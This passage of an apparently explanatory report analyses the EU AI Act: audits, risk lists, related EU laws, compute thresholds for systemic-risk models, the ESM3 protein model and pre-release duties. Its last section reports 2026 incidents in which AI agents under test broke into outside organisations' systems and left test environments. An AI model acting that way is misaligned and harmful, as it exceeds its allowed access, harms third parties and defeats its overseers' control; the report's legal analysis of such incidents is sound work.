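The paper's main evidence is that outsiders have found harms that internal checks missed or did not disclose. Journalists showed that a system Rotterdam used to detect welfare fraud disproportionately targeted people with low incomes. The paper also cites a US case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. This case is weaker evidence than the paper suggests, because the court had only allowed an age discrimination claim to proceed collectively. Neither system had gone through the Act's own procedure, so the cases cast doubt on self-assessment in general but do not show how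 well the Act's version will work. Two of the nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company, and such companies would gain business from compulsory audits.

Berendt and colleagues concede that an outside audit cannot guarantee that a system is safe. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs and colleagues question whether various procedures in the Act, many borrowed from older product laws, are suitable for assessing AI. Audits would also add to providers' compliance burden.

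The larger problem is that auditors, like providers, need an agreed limit on unequal outcomes. An auditor can establish that a tool invites men twice as often as women, and can discover that a provider concealed this, but cannot say whether the tool should fail without such a limit. Outside audits would do more to catch careless or dishonest providers than to resolve uncertainty about what the law requires.

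### Whether the lists match the risks

Martin Ebers, a legal scholar, favours regulating AI according to risk but argues that the Act does not really do this. He says its lists of uses came from political compromise more than evidence. When the Commission drafted the Act, it relied heavily on public consultations and acknowledged that solid evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Parliament and the member states then added more uses with little explanation.

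Ebers expects the lists to regulate too much in some places and too little in others. A tool that merely improves the wording of a document may fall under Annex III because of the sector where it is used, and its provider then has to show that an exemption applies. Healthcare software that does not legally count as a medical device may escape almost all the requirements, even though it affects patients. He also objects that the Act does not weigh risks against benefits. EU law on medical devices can allow a risk if the medical benefit outweighs it. It is unclear whether the AI Act would allow a very accurate diagnostic system whose reasoning nobody can explain.

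A company can reduce the probability that a machine injures someone, but a violation of a fundamental right is either legal or illegal, and he thinks a scale of risk obscures this.

Teichmann, by contrast, sees the four levels as a reasonable combination of precaution and proportionality, with bans for intolerable uses and few or no duties for ordinary ones. He argues that the Act does consider benefits, since it permits high-risk uses on the assumption that, with proper controls, their benefits outweigh their risks. He accepts that some harm will remain and that deciding how much is tolerable requires political and ethical judgement.

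Ebers is persuasive on the evidence, but legislators could hardly have calculated the risks when the assessments available to them were mostly qualitative. A fixed list is also practical, because a company can look up whether a use such as recruitment is on it. If every system needed its own risk classification, providers would make even more of the judgements that critics already hesitate to leave to them. Ebers would keep the Act, and thinks the Commission can correct much of it through guidelines and changes to the lists. He notes that the Commission must already consider benefits when it adds a use to Annex III.

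### What other EU laws add

**Data protection and equality.** The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the rejected applicant some protection. It restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, and gives people the right to human intervention and to meaningful information about the logic involved. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning may apply to a ranking that a recruiter follows without much thought. EU equality law also covers hiring, including the stage before any formal procedure begins. Both laws apply now, but they help mainly after the decision and only if the applicant suspects that something went wrong.

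**Platforms and political advertising.** The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks such as election manipulation. The EU's regulation on political advertising addresses some of the microtargeting that worried the Austrian assessors. It requires campaigns to get voters' explicit consent before using their personal data to target online advertisements, and bans campaigns from profiling people by sensitive characteristics such as religion or ethnic origin. Neither law is designed for private conversations in which a chatbot gradually changes someone's mind.

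The AI Act's labels do not fill this gap. As Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) explains, a label shows how content was made, but not whether it is true or who stands behind it, and fraudsters are the least likely to use one. The Act's requirement that providers build detectable marks into generated content helps a little, because it applies whatever the user intends. But people cannot see these marks, so they depend on someone else to check.

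**Competition.** The Digital Markets Act restricts certain practices of the largest online companies. *Risk without borders*, an analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, argues that this law does not address these companies' data advantages or the computing power of the big cloud providers. General competition law can punish a company for abusing a dominant position, but not simply for having one.

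**Copyright.** A 2019 EU directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for automated analysis, unless the copyright owner has opted out. AI companies rely on this exception to train their models. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. Authors therefore have to opt out to be protected, and the exception gives them no right to payment if they don't.

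**Work and the environment.** Annex III covers software that allocates tasks or monitors employees, and a separate directive on platform work regulates the algorithms that manage couriers and drivers. The AI Act has no rule about people in other countries who review disturbing content for AI developers, and does not try to prevent job losses. Providers of general-purpose models must document energy consumption, and EU energy law requires larger data centres to report their use of energy and water. Neither requirement limits how much AI may consume.

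**Liability.** Companies that break the AI Act can be fined, but the Act does not give victims a general right to compensation. A new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective system can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was negligent, and a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, which may matter in cases about companion chatbots. It does not cover discrimination or loss of privacy on their own.

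In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A person who suffers discrimination from a hiring tool can still sue under equality law or the GDPR, but has to obtain much of the technical evidence without these rules.

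**Military use.** The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Elcano Royal Institute attributes this to defence being a national responsibility within the EU. If a system has both civilian and military uses, the Act covers its civilian uses. The Act is unlikely to be amended to regulate autonomous weapons, which leaves the matter to governments and international agreements.

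### A test against malicious uses

The Elcano analysis starts from possible misuses of AI rather than from the Act's own lists. It identifies nine ways someone might deliberately use AI to cause harm, drawing on safety organisations, research and reported incidents, then looks for provisions in the Act that address them.

| Coverage found | Malicious uses |
|---|---|
| None, or only incidental | Biological and chemical weapons; AI that someone deliberately sets loose with destructive goals; autonomous weapons; concentration of power |
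| Partial or indirect | Disinformation and persuasion; fake and abusive content; fraud; cyber attack |
| Relatively extensive | State surveillance and oppression |

Elcano considers the uneven coverage largely deliberate. Fraud and cyber attacks were crimes long before AI, and legislators did not want to regulate them twice. The Act places no duties on private users. Elcano accepts that monitoring them would require mass surveillance, but thinks criminal law is a weak deterrent when AI makes crime so much easier.

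Elcano's analysis is based on legal texts, so it cannot show how much harm the rules prevent. Elcano also assessed the Act as a template for other countries, which may not have the EU's laws on platforms or data protection. Those laws do apply inside the EU, so people there are better covered than the table suggests. For biological weapons and destructive AI, Elcano found only general duties on the most capable models. Judging how much protection those duties give requires examining the models themselves rather than lists of uses.

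One of its criticisms is out of date. Elcano wrote before the Omnibus became law and found no specific ban on non-consensual sexual images or AI-generated child abuse material, only labelling duties that users could easily get around. The prohibition of December 2026 fills that gap in the text of the law. The favourable result for state surveillance should be treated with caution, because the Act's national security exclusion leaves out some of the most intrusive systems.

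Elcano argues that telling users they are talking to a machine does not remove its power to persuade them, and cites suicides and a murder linked to chatbots as proof. The causes of such cases are often uncertain, but the criticism still holds, because many people who grow attached to a companion chatbot know that it is software. The Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people may cover the worst products, but most companion chatbots fall outside the uses in Annex III, and no provision requires their providers to limit dependence as such.

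### Coverage of the first eight hazards

In the table, "covered" means binding rules already apply to the main forms of the hazard, even if their enforcement is untested. "Partly covered" means the rules miss an important part of the hazard, do not apply yet, or require only disclosure. "Not covered" means no rule deals with the hazard's main source.

| Hazard | Rating | Main provisions | What is missing |
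|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Partly covered | AI Act, Article 6 and Annex III; equality law; GDPR | High-risk duties start in December 2027; no agreed limit for bias |
| Loss of privacy | Covered | GDPR; AI Act, Article 5, on scraping faces and generating sexual images | Reliable ways to remove personal data from a trained model |
| Disinformation and manipulation | Partly covered | AI Act, Articles 5 and 50, and Annex III on influencing elections; Digital Services Act; political advertising regulation | Effective rules on personal persuasion by chatbots; labels do not stop fraudsters |
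| Copying of protected works | Partly covered | 2019 copyright directive, Article 4; AI Act, Article 53 | Protection or payment for authors who have not opted out |
| Market power | Not covered | None in the AI Act; the Digital Markets Act and competition law restrict some conduct | Rules on the concentration of data and computing power |
| Harm to workers | Partly covered | AI Act, Article 5 on emotion recognition and Annex III on employment; platform work directive | Rules on job losses and on content reviewers outside the EU |
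| Environmental burden | Partly covered | AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI, on documenting energy; reporting by data centres under EU energy law | Any limit on consumption |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Partly covered | AI Act, Article 5 on exploiting vulnerability and Article 50 on disclosure; Product Liability Directive | A duty to prevent or reduce dependence |

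## Which models count as posing systemic risk

The last three of the eleven hazards (cyber attack, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control) fall mainly under the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Those rules require only providers of models "with systemic risk" to assess and reduce such dangers. The provider of a dangerous model outside that class has no duty under these rules to find out how dangerous it is.

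### Three definitions that build on one another

According to the definitions on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a *general-purpose AI model* shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems. A model that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping does not count until the company places it on the market. Gstrein and colleagues expected this broad wording to need further interpretation, and suggested that its flexibility may have won legislators over.

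*High-impact capabilities* are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the level required rises as AI improves.

*Systemic risk* is a risk specific to those high-impact capabilities. It must significantly affect the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the businesses and products that build on the models.

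A company cannot easily tell whether its model has "significant generality", so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it thinks no other type of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

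The test has exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP. In rare cases, a model that fails the test still counts as general-purpose because it can do a wide range of tasks well. The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### The threshold of 10²⁵

According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes high-impact capabilities when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the Commission's figure for a general-purpose model. The Omnibus kept this threshold, but the Commission can change it, or add benchmarks and other indicators, through a delegated act without reopening the whole law.

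For many language models, a provider can estimate the total from the number of parameters (the values inside the model that training sets) and the number of tokens (the short pieces of text the model trains on).

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is roughly the number of operations that each parameter needs for each token. The European Commission works through the sum for an unnamed language model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens:

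6 × (1.7 × 10⁹) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.7 × 10²³

This model is well above the figure for a general-purpose model, but has less than 4% of the computing that triggers the presumption of systemic risk. Now imagine a model with 100 billion parameters and the same training text:

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵

The larger model uses more than twice the threshold. With 36 trillion tokens, a model crosses the line at about 46 billion parameters.

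A provider can also estimate the computing power used by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For one common type of chip, the Commission assumes a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and that the chip achieves half of it. At that rate, 10,000 chips reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over three weeks. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%.

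Providers should make the estimate before the main training run, since they have to reserve the chips in advance anyway. A provider that expects to cross the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission can therefore learn about a model before it is finished.

### Rebuttal, designation and modified models

A provider whose model crosses the threshold can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results showing that the model is not among the most advanced. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees, the duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

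The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of the systemic-risk class, because it regards them as a way of managing a risk that still exists. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the law requires a model both to have high-impact capabilities and to actually pose a systemic risk, so a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards might not qualify. The Commission's approach is safer for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards after downloading them.

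The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Hacker and colleagues point out that only one of these concerns computing. The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

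Companies often take someone else's model and train it further. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the company would have to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If it cannot find out or estimate the original total, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, which for a systemic risk model is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

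The Commission made the limit proportional because the same extra training data takes more computing to process on a larger model. It expects few modifications to reach the limit at present. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is, because a small amount of extra training, normally far below the one-third limit, can weaken a model's safeguards. In its guidelines, the Commission justifies the limit on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of a very large modification, which implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones.

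### Why a fixed number drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Suppose an ability such as giving reliable help with a cyber attack takes 10²⁵ FLOP of training today. The table shows how much it would take in later years if training became three or six times as efficient each year. Both rates are illustrative.

| Years from now | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold improvement a year |
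|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a company could match a model's ability three years later with less than 4% of the original computing. If it falls sixfold each year, the new model would use less than 10²³ FLOP, the level the Commission uses as a guide for identifying general-purpose models.

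The Commission could lower the threshold, but this would solve only part of the problem. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which will also have improved. After three years, a model that gives the same help with cyber attacks may no longer be close to the best, and so may not legally have high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem", in which a model can lose its classification because newer models have overtaken it, even though its use and risks have not changed.

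The threshold can also be too low. As companies spend more on training, ordinary models cross 10²⁵ floating-point operations too, and their providers have to notify the Commission and argue that the models do not pose systemic risk. Raising the threshold would better identify the most advanced models, but more models that pose a particular danger would fall below it.

Computing that a company uses after the main training run complicates the measure further. Companies often improve a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. The provider must add this computing to the total if it takes place before deployment.

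The computing a model uses to answer questions does not count toward its training total. Suppose a user has a model attempt a difficult problem 100 times and keeps the best answer. This takes about 100 times as much computing as a single attempt and may produce a much better result, but the training total stays the same. Two models with the same training total can therefore differ greatly in what they can do in practice.

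Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, creates another gap. The small model can come close to the large one's performance at a fraction of the cost. Its provider does not have to count the computing that trained the large model, but must generally count the computing used to generate the training examples, unless those examples are publicly available. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, warn that the small model probably inherits risks from the large one even if it falls below the threshold. They read the guidelines as treating a distilled version as part of the original model when the same provider makes it, but not when another company does.

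### ESM3 and models that do not use language

A model can also fall outside the rules because of its type of output. ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A user provides part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Biologists can use it to try out thousands of variants on a computer before making any in a laboratory, which could help them develop medicines.

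ESM3 comes in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Researchers can download the smallest for free. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the two larger versions only through an online service with safety filters.

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examined whether ESM3 could help someone make a biological weapon. They divided an attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 might make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon. They based this on the model's documentation and their own judgement, not on experiments. They acknowledge that access to materials and a laboratory remains a serious obstacle, and that other researchers doubt whether current biological tools add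 much to the real danger.

They then compared ESM3 with the law, step by step.

1. *Use in other systems.* ESM3 clearly meets this part of the definition of a general-purpose model, because other software can use its predictions to rank or design proteins.
2. *Generality.* The Act is ambiguous. One of its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the law, suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. The next recital gives only text, audio, images and video as examples. The Act does not say whether many different tasks within biology are enough.
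3. *Language.* The Commission's guidelines look for a model that generates language, by which they appear to mean human language. ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also list models of physical systems among their examples of models that are not general-purpose.
4. *Systemic risk.* ESM3 is below 10²⁵ FLOP, so the presumption does not apply. The Commission could otherwise consider designating it. Annex XIII even mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, and another recital mentions AI that makes weapons easier to develop. But only a general-purpose model can receive a designation, so the doubts about generality and language block this route as well.

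Qureshi and colleagues appear to overstate the computing used to train the smallest ESM3 model. They state that even this model took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about ten times the guidelines' figure of 10²³ for a general-purpose model. But they also report 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens, which give about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP under the Commission's formula, well below the guidelines' figure. The larger number may belong to the 98-billion-parameter version. If so, the smallest version, which is the easiest to obtain, fails the guidelines' test on computing as well as language, and removing the language requirement would not be enough for it to count as a general-purpose model.

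The paper also does not discuss the exception for models that fail the guidelines' test but can still do a wide range of tasks. The Commission could apply this exception to ESM3 without rewriting its guidelines, but it would have to accept that generality within one science is enough. A model that only designs proteins does not obviously fit the exception, and the provider could challenge the decision in court.

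Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission interpret "generality" broadly and designate ESM3, then revise the guidelines to match. The Commission can do both without new legislation. A more secure solution would be to amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a specialised model that is not general-purpose, but this would take much longer. They also suggest using other laws, such as EU export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

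The same gap may apply to other biological models, including AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Regardless of how ESM3 is finally classified, the Act's strictest rules for models may not cover specialised tools that could help make biological weapons, even though the Act names these weapons as a concern.

### Risks that weaker models share

The Act requires a systemic risk to be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues discuss three meanings this could have.

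The word could refer to whole categories of risk, such as cyber attacks or discrimination. Almost nothing would then qualify, because older models can contribute to these harms too. It could instead refer to any ability the most advanced models have, even a common one such as writing text, and then almost any serious harm from a general-purpose model could qualify.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broad reading of the law, but conclude that it supports a reading based on the level of risk. Under this reading, a risk is specific to the most advanced models if it is considerably greater in them than in weaker ones. For example, the risk of a biological attack counts if an advanced model gives a would-be attacker much more help than an older one does. Bias against women does not count if old and new models are equally biased, however much harm it does.

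This leaves out some real harms. Image models far from the frontier have produced fake nude pictures of real people, and outdated AI has caused repeated failures in banking. Article 5 now bans AI systems made to produce such pictures, so another part of the Act may still cover a harm that the systemic risk rules don't. But this approach requires a separate rule for each harm, and legislators may write it only after the harm has occurred.

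Hacker and colleagues also compare the Act with financial regulation, where the idea of systemic risk comes from. Financial regulators worry about failures that spread from one bank to others. The Act's test is based on the abilities of a single model, so it may miss harms that arise when many organisations rely on similar models and all make the same mistake. For example, if most employers screened applicants with tools built on similar models, the same people might be rejected everywhere.

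Another objection is that the definition requires an impact on the EU market. If only economic or commercial effects count, large-scale discrimination could fall outside the definition, because it violates people's rights without necessarily disrupting trade. Hacker and colleagues prefer to treat fundamental rights as part of the legal order that makes up the EU market. The definition partly supports this reading because it lists harm to fundamental rights among the ways a risk can affect the market, but they admit that the wording is inconclusive. The restriction matters less for a major cyber attack or an epidemic, which would plainly disrupt the economy.

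They propose separating two decisions that the Act combines. Legislators would first define systemic risk by the harm a model can do, then use computing power, benchmark results, release date or company size to decide which providers should have the extra duties. The law could still exempt a small company's model, but the exemption would no longer imply that the model was harmless.

### Whether to count computing at all

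Meyers and colleagues wrote their paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, as part of a project whose supporters included Amazon and Microsoft. Both companies have an interest in how the EU regulates models, but they are not responsible for the paper's contents.

Their main objection is that the threshold breaks with technological neutrality, the principle that a law should regulate what a technology does, not how it works. The Act's definition of an AI system follows this principle, because it covers any method that produces the relevant kind of output. The threshold instead assumes that companies build powerful AI by training ever larger models on ever more data. Companies can also improve their models with better data, distillation or reinforcement learning, or combine several small models into one capable system. A model or system built in these ways may stay below the threshold while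 a less capable model that took more computing exceeds it.

Meyers and colleagues add that a simple numerical threshold changes how people behave. Companies and officials may spend their time calculating FLOP when they should be assessing what a model can do, and some companies may design their training to stay just under the limit.

One proposed alternative is the number of users. It is easier to measure, harder to manipulate and independent of the technology, and harm often grows with the number of people exposed. The Digital Services Act already places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A user threshold would suit disinformation or emotional dependence better than biological weapons, because one capable person could cause a disaster with a model that hardly anyone else uses. The number of users is also unknown before a model is released.

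The strongest argument for using training compute is that a provider can estimate it before training begins, whereas benchmark tests can only be run once the model has been built. According to Meyers and colleagues, supporters of the threshold also argue that outsiders can check the figure and that models trained with more compute have generally performed better. Training compute is therefore a reasonable first filter, even though it cannot measure how dangerous a model is.

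A high threshold also protects small companies. Few will use millions of chip-hours to train a single model, so most can tell immediately that the presumption does not apply to them. Hacker and colleagues accept this protection as a legitimate reason for a threshold, along with legal clarity and the need to direct supervisors towards the most likely sources of danger.

Meyers and colleagues expect the threshold to matter less over time. Simple thresholds remain useful in EU merger control because companies in every sector propose mergers and officials cannot study them all in depth. Far fewer companies make the most capable AI models, so the AI Office could eventually assess each model in more detail. That would take more expert staff than checking a single number.

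Designation by the Commission and alerts from the scientific panel are supposed to catch dangerous models that the threshold misses. They make the threshold less decisive than critics sometimes suggest, but they depend on someone noticing the model. A provider whose model is below the threshold normally has no duty to notify the Commission, so officials and experts may not hear of the model until it is released. The provider's extra duties start only once the Commission has informed it of the designation, and by then people may already have downloaded the model if its weights are open.

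## Whether the duties apply before a model is released

A model can meet every definition of systemic risk and still fall outside the Act's rules while only its developer has access to it. Whether the Act applies before release mainly concerned specialist lawyers until the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during testing.

### What triggers the duties

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the Act covers an AI system once its provider places it on the EU market or puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, the article lists only placing on the market, which means first supplying the model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge.

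Article 2 also contains two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes any research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for "testing in real world conditions".

The scientific exclusion is unlikely to cover a model that a company intends to sell. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, reads it as covering only models with no other purpose, such as models that researchers deliberately train with a fault to study that fault. Pistillo works for Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI. The dispute over commercial models is therefore mostly about Article 2(8).

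That exclusion makes sense for ordinary products. A lift still in the factory cannot injure the public, so inspectors can wait until the manufacturer sells it. But an AI agent can do harm while it is still inside the company if it reaches the internet.

The rules for the most capable models do cover development before release. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* notes that Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks connected with the models' development. Signatories of the Code of Practice promise to do this throughout a model's life, including before release. They also promise to continue developing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable.

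These rules are easy to reconcile when a provider later sells the model, because the provider must then be able to show that it managed the risks from the start. They are much harder to apply to a model that never reaches the market. A model used only for research or development does not yet count as general-purpose, so a company can argue that it has no regulated model and therefore no risks it must assess.

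LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (April 2025) already described the duties during development and the limits of the research exclusion as uncertain. The AI Office had promised to clarify what providers must do before release, but Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) found no significant explanation in the Commission's final guidelines.

### Models that only their makers use

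AI companies often use a more capable model internally than any they sell. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Companies use these models partly to help design and train the next ones, which could make development too fast for people to supervise. The Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. But the Act does not expressly mention internal use, whereas a Californian law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from it.

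Pistillo argues that the Act covers most internal use anyway. His main argument has four steps.

1. A model needs other software to be useful inside a company, for instance to give it access to files and computers. The model and this software together form an AI system.
2. The company supplies the system to its own staff. If they use it in the EU, the company has put it into service for its own use there.
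3. Recital 97 of the Act treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service.
4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply, even though no customer has used the model.

The third step is the weakest. Under the same recital, the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and people's rights are not affected. Pistillo mentions this only in a footnote, although it seriously limits his argument. When discussing another recital, he also notes that recitals cannot override a law's articles. A company could use this against him, because Article 2 does not mention putting general-purpose models into service.

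According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duties apply to models used in internal processes if those processes are essential to a product or service for third parties, or affect people's rights in the EU. This would probably include a model that screens every customer request for misuse, because the service depends on it, but probably not one that summarises the company's own meetings.

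A model that writes the training code for next year's product is harder to classify. The company could say no product exists yet, while the Commission could reply that the product will depend on this work. Pistillo would count such work as product development. He supports this with EU chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions differently from work on a product or production process. He admits the comparison is imperfect, since some pure science is done on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider.

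Where staff use the model also matters. If they all work in California, the company may not have put anything into service in the EU. But the Act also covers foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, so sending the results to a European office might be enough to bring a system under the Act. Pistillo offers these as possible interpretations and considers the question open.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

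In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during a test its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Days later, Anthropic said that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission during cybersecurity tests. According to The Indian Express, Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. Google reported in September that a Gemini model had also accessed the systems of three companies.

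The July disclosures came before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, but the duties had already applied for almost a year. Whether the companies broke them depends on the answers to four questions.

The model may already have been on the EU market, since companies test models they already sell as well as unreleased ones. If EU customers could already use it, its provider plainly had duties, though the provider might argue that the version under test was a separate, unreleased model. If the model was unreleased, the break-in did not obviously place it on the market. The law defines that as supplying a model in the course of a commercial activity, and no one supplied the model to Hugging Face.

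The strongest argument that the research exclusion ended when the agents reached outside systems is that it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents were acting on real computers. But the Act's definitions refer to the people who participate in such tests, which suggests planned trials, and Anthropic had meant its model to work in a simulation. The Commission could also argue that breaking into another organisation is not research. This fits the purpose of the exclusion, but Article 2(8) covers "any" testing activity before release, and the agents were carrying out a test.

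If the companies' staff were already using the same model in the EU for everyday work, Pistillo's argument implies that it was in service before the test began and that the exclusion had already ended, regardless of what the agents did.

According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the guidelines define the serious incidents that companies must report for models by the same list of harms the Act uses for AI systems. The list includes death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

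A break-in does not automatically cause any of these. It might qualify if the agents obtained personal data, since data protection is a fundamental right, or if they did serious damage. In another OpenAI incident, agents filled a dormant German wiki with messages. OpenAI reported it, although Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it met the definition. The Code of Practice makes such reporting easier by stating that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing". Its signatories must take account of "near misses" when they reassess risks, although the Act does not mention them.

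The Commission has interpreted the reporting duty more broadly in another case. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to submit a required report about an incident in May. OpenAI's models had left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. If that report was required, the duty must cover at least some incidents during testing. The early warnings about the July incidents would not necessarily count as formal reports.

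If the companies broke any duty besides the one to file reports on time, it was most likely the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that, according to people familiar with the case, the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would have to examine what each company knew about its agents' abilities and what precautions it took, because a break-in alone would not prove that the precautions were inadequate.

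Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, raised a similar problem about the new Product Liability Directive in an interview with Soares. A manufacturer can argue in its defence that a product left its control against its will. Gori asked whether an AI company should only have to say that it did not want the incident to happen, or whether authorities should assess what the company did to prevent it.

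### Two readings of the law

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers think the Act does not cover models in testing because of its research exclusion. Their reading closely follows the wording of Article 2(8), and Gori describes the Act as "product legislation" built around market release. But he thinks there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

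An unnamed Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico, an Italian technology news site, gave a different interpretation. The official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example.

This reading has little support in Article 2, which does not mention escape from a test or effects on the EU market. The Act uses an effect on the EU market to define systemic risk, not to determine when the law applies to a model. The facts may also be less certain than the official implied. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission asked both companies in October whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations.

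There is also the practical objection that if the duties start only when an agent escapes, the company has no duty under the Act to prevent the escape. The Commission could punish a slow response or a missing report, but not a failure to take the most useful precautions, which come before an escape.

Soares has a stronger argument from the Commission, which said that providers of advanced models must manage systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run, the first stage of training. Article 55 supports this because it covers risks from development. On this view, an escape is evidence that a provider may have neglected a duty it already had.

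The two Commission statements are hard to reconcile. If the duties begin with pre-training, they must also apply during testing. The official may have meant only that the Commission would not enforce the duties during ordinary tests, but that would be an enforcement policy, which the Commission could change at any time.

Public statements by named officials do not settle whether the duties apply before release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in Dublin on 14 October that the AI Office had asked providers about security, external evaluation and monitoring. She did not name any companies, as Constantin notes. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the inquiry to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. In December, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg that both companies had replied to requests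 for information, but said the Commission had taken no further step.

The argument that the duties cover a model's whole life cycle is persuasive for a model that its provider later sells in the EU, because Article 55 would otherwise add little to the checks at release. It is weaker for a model that the company never releases. Such a model could be just as dangerous, but Article 2 and the definition of a general-purpose model both support the view that the duties do not apply to it.

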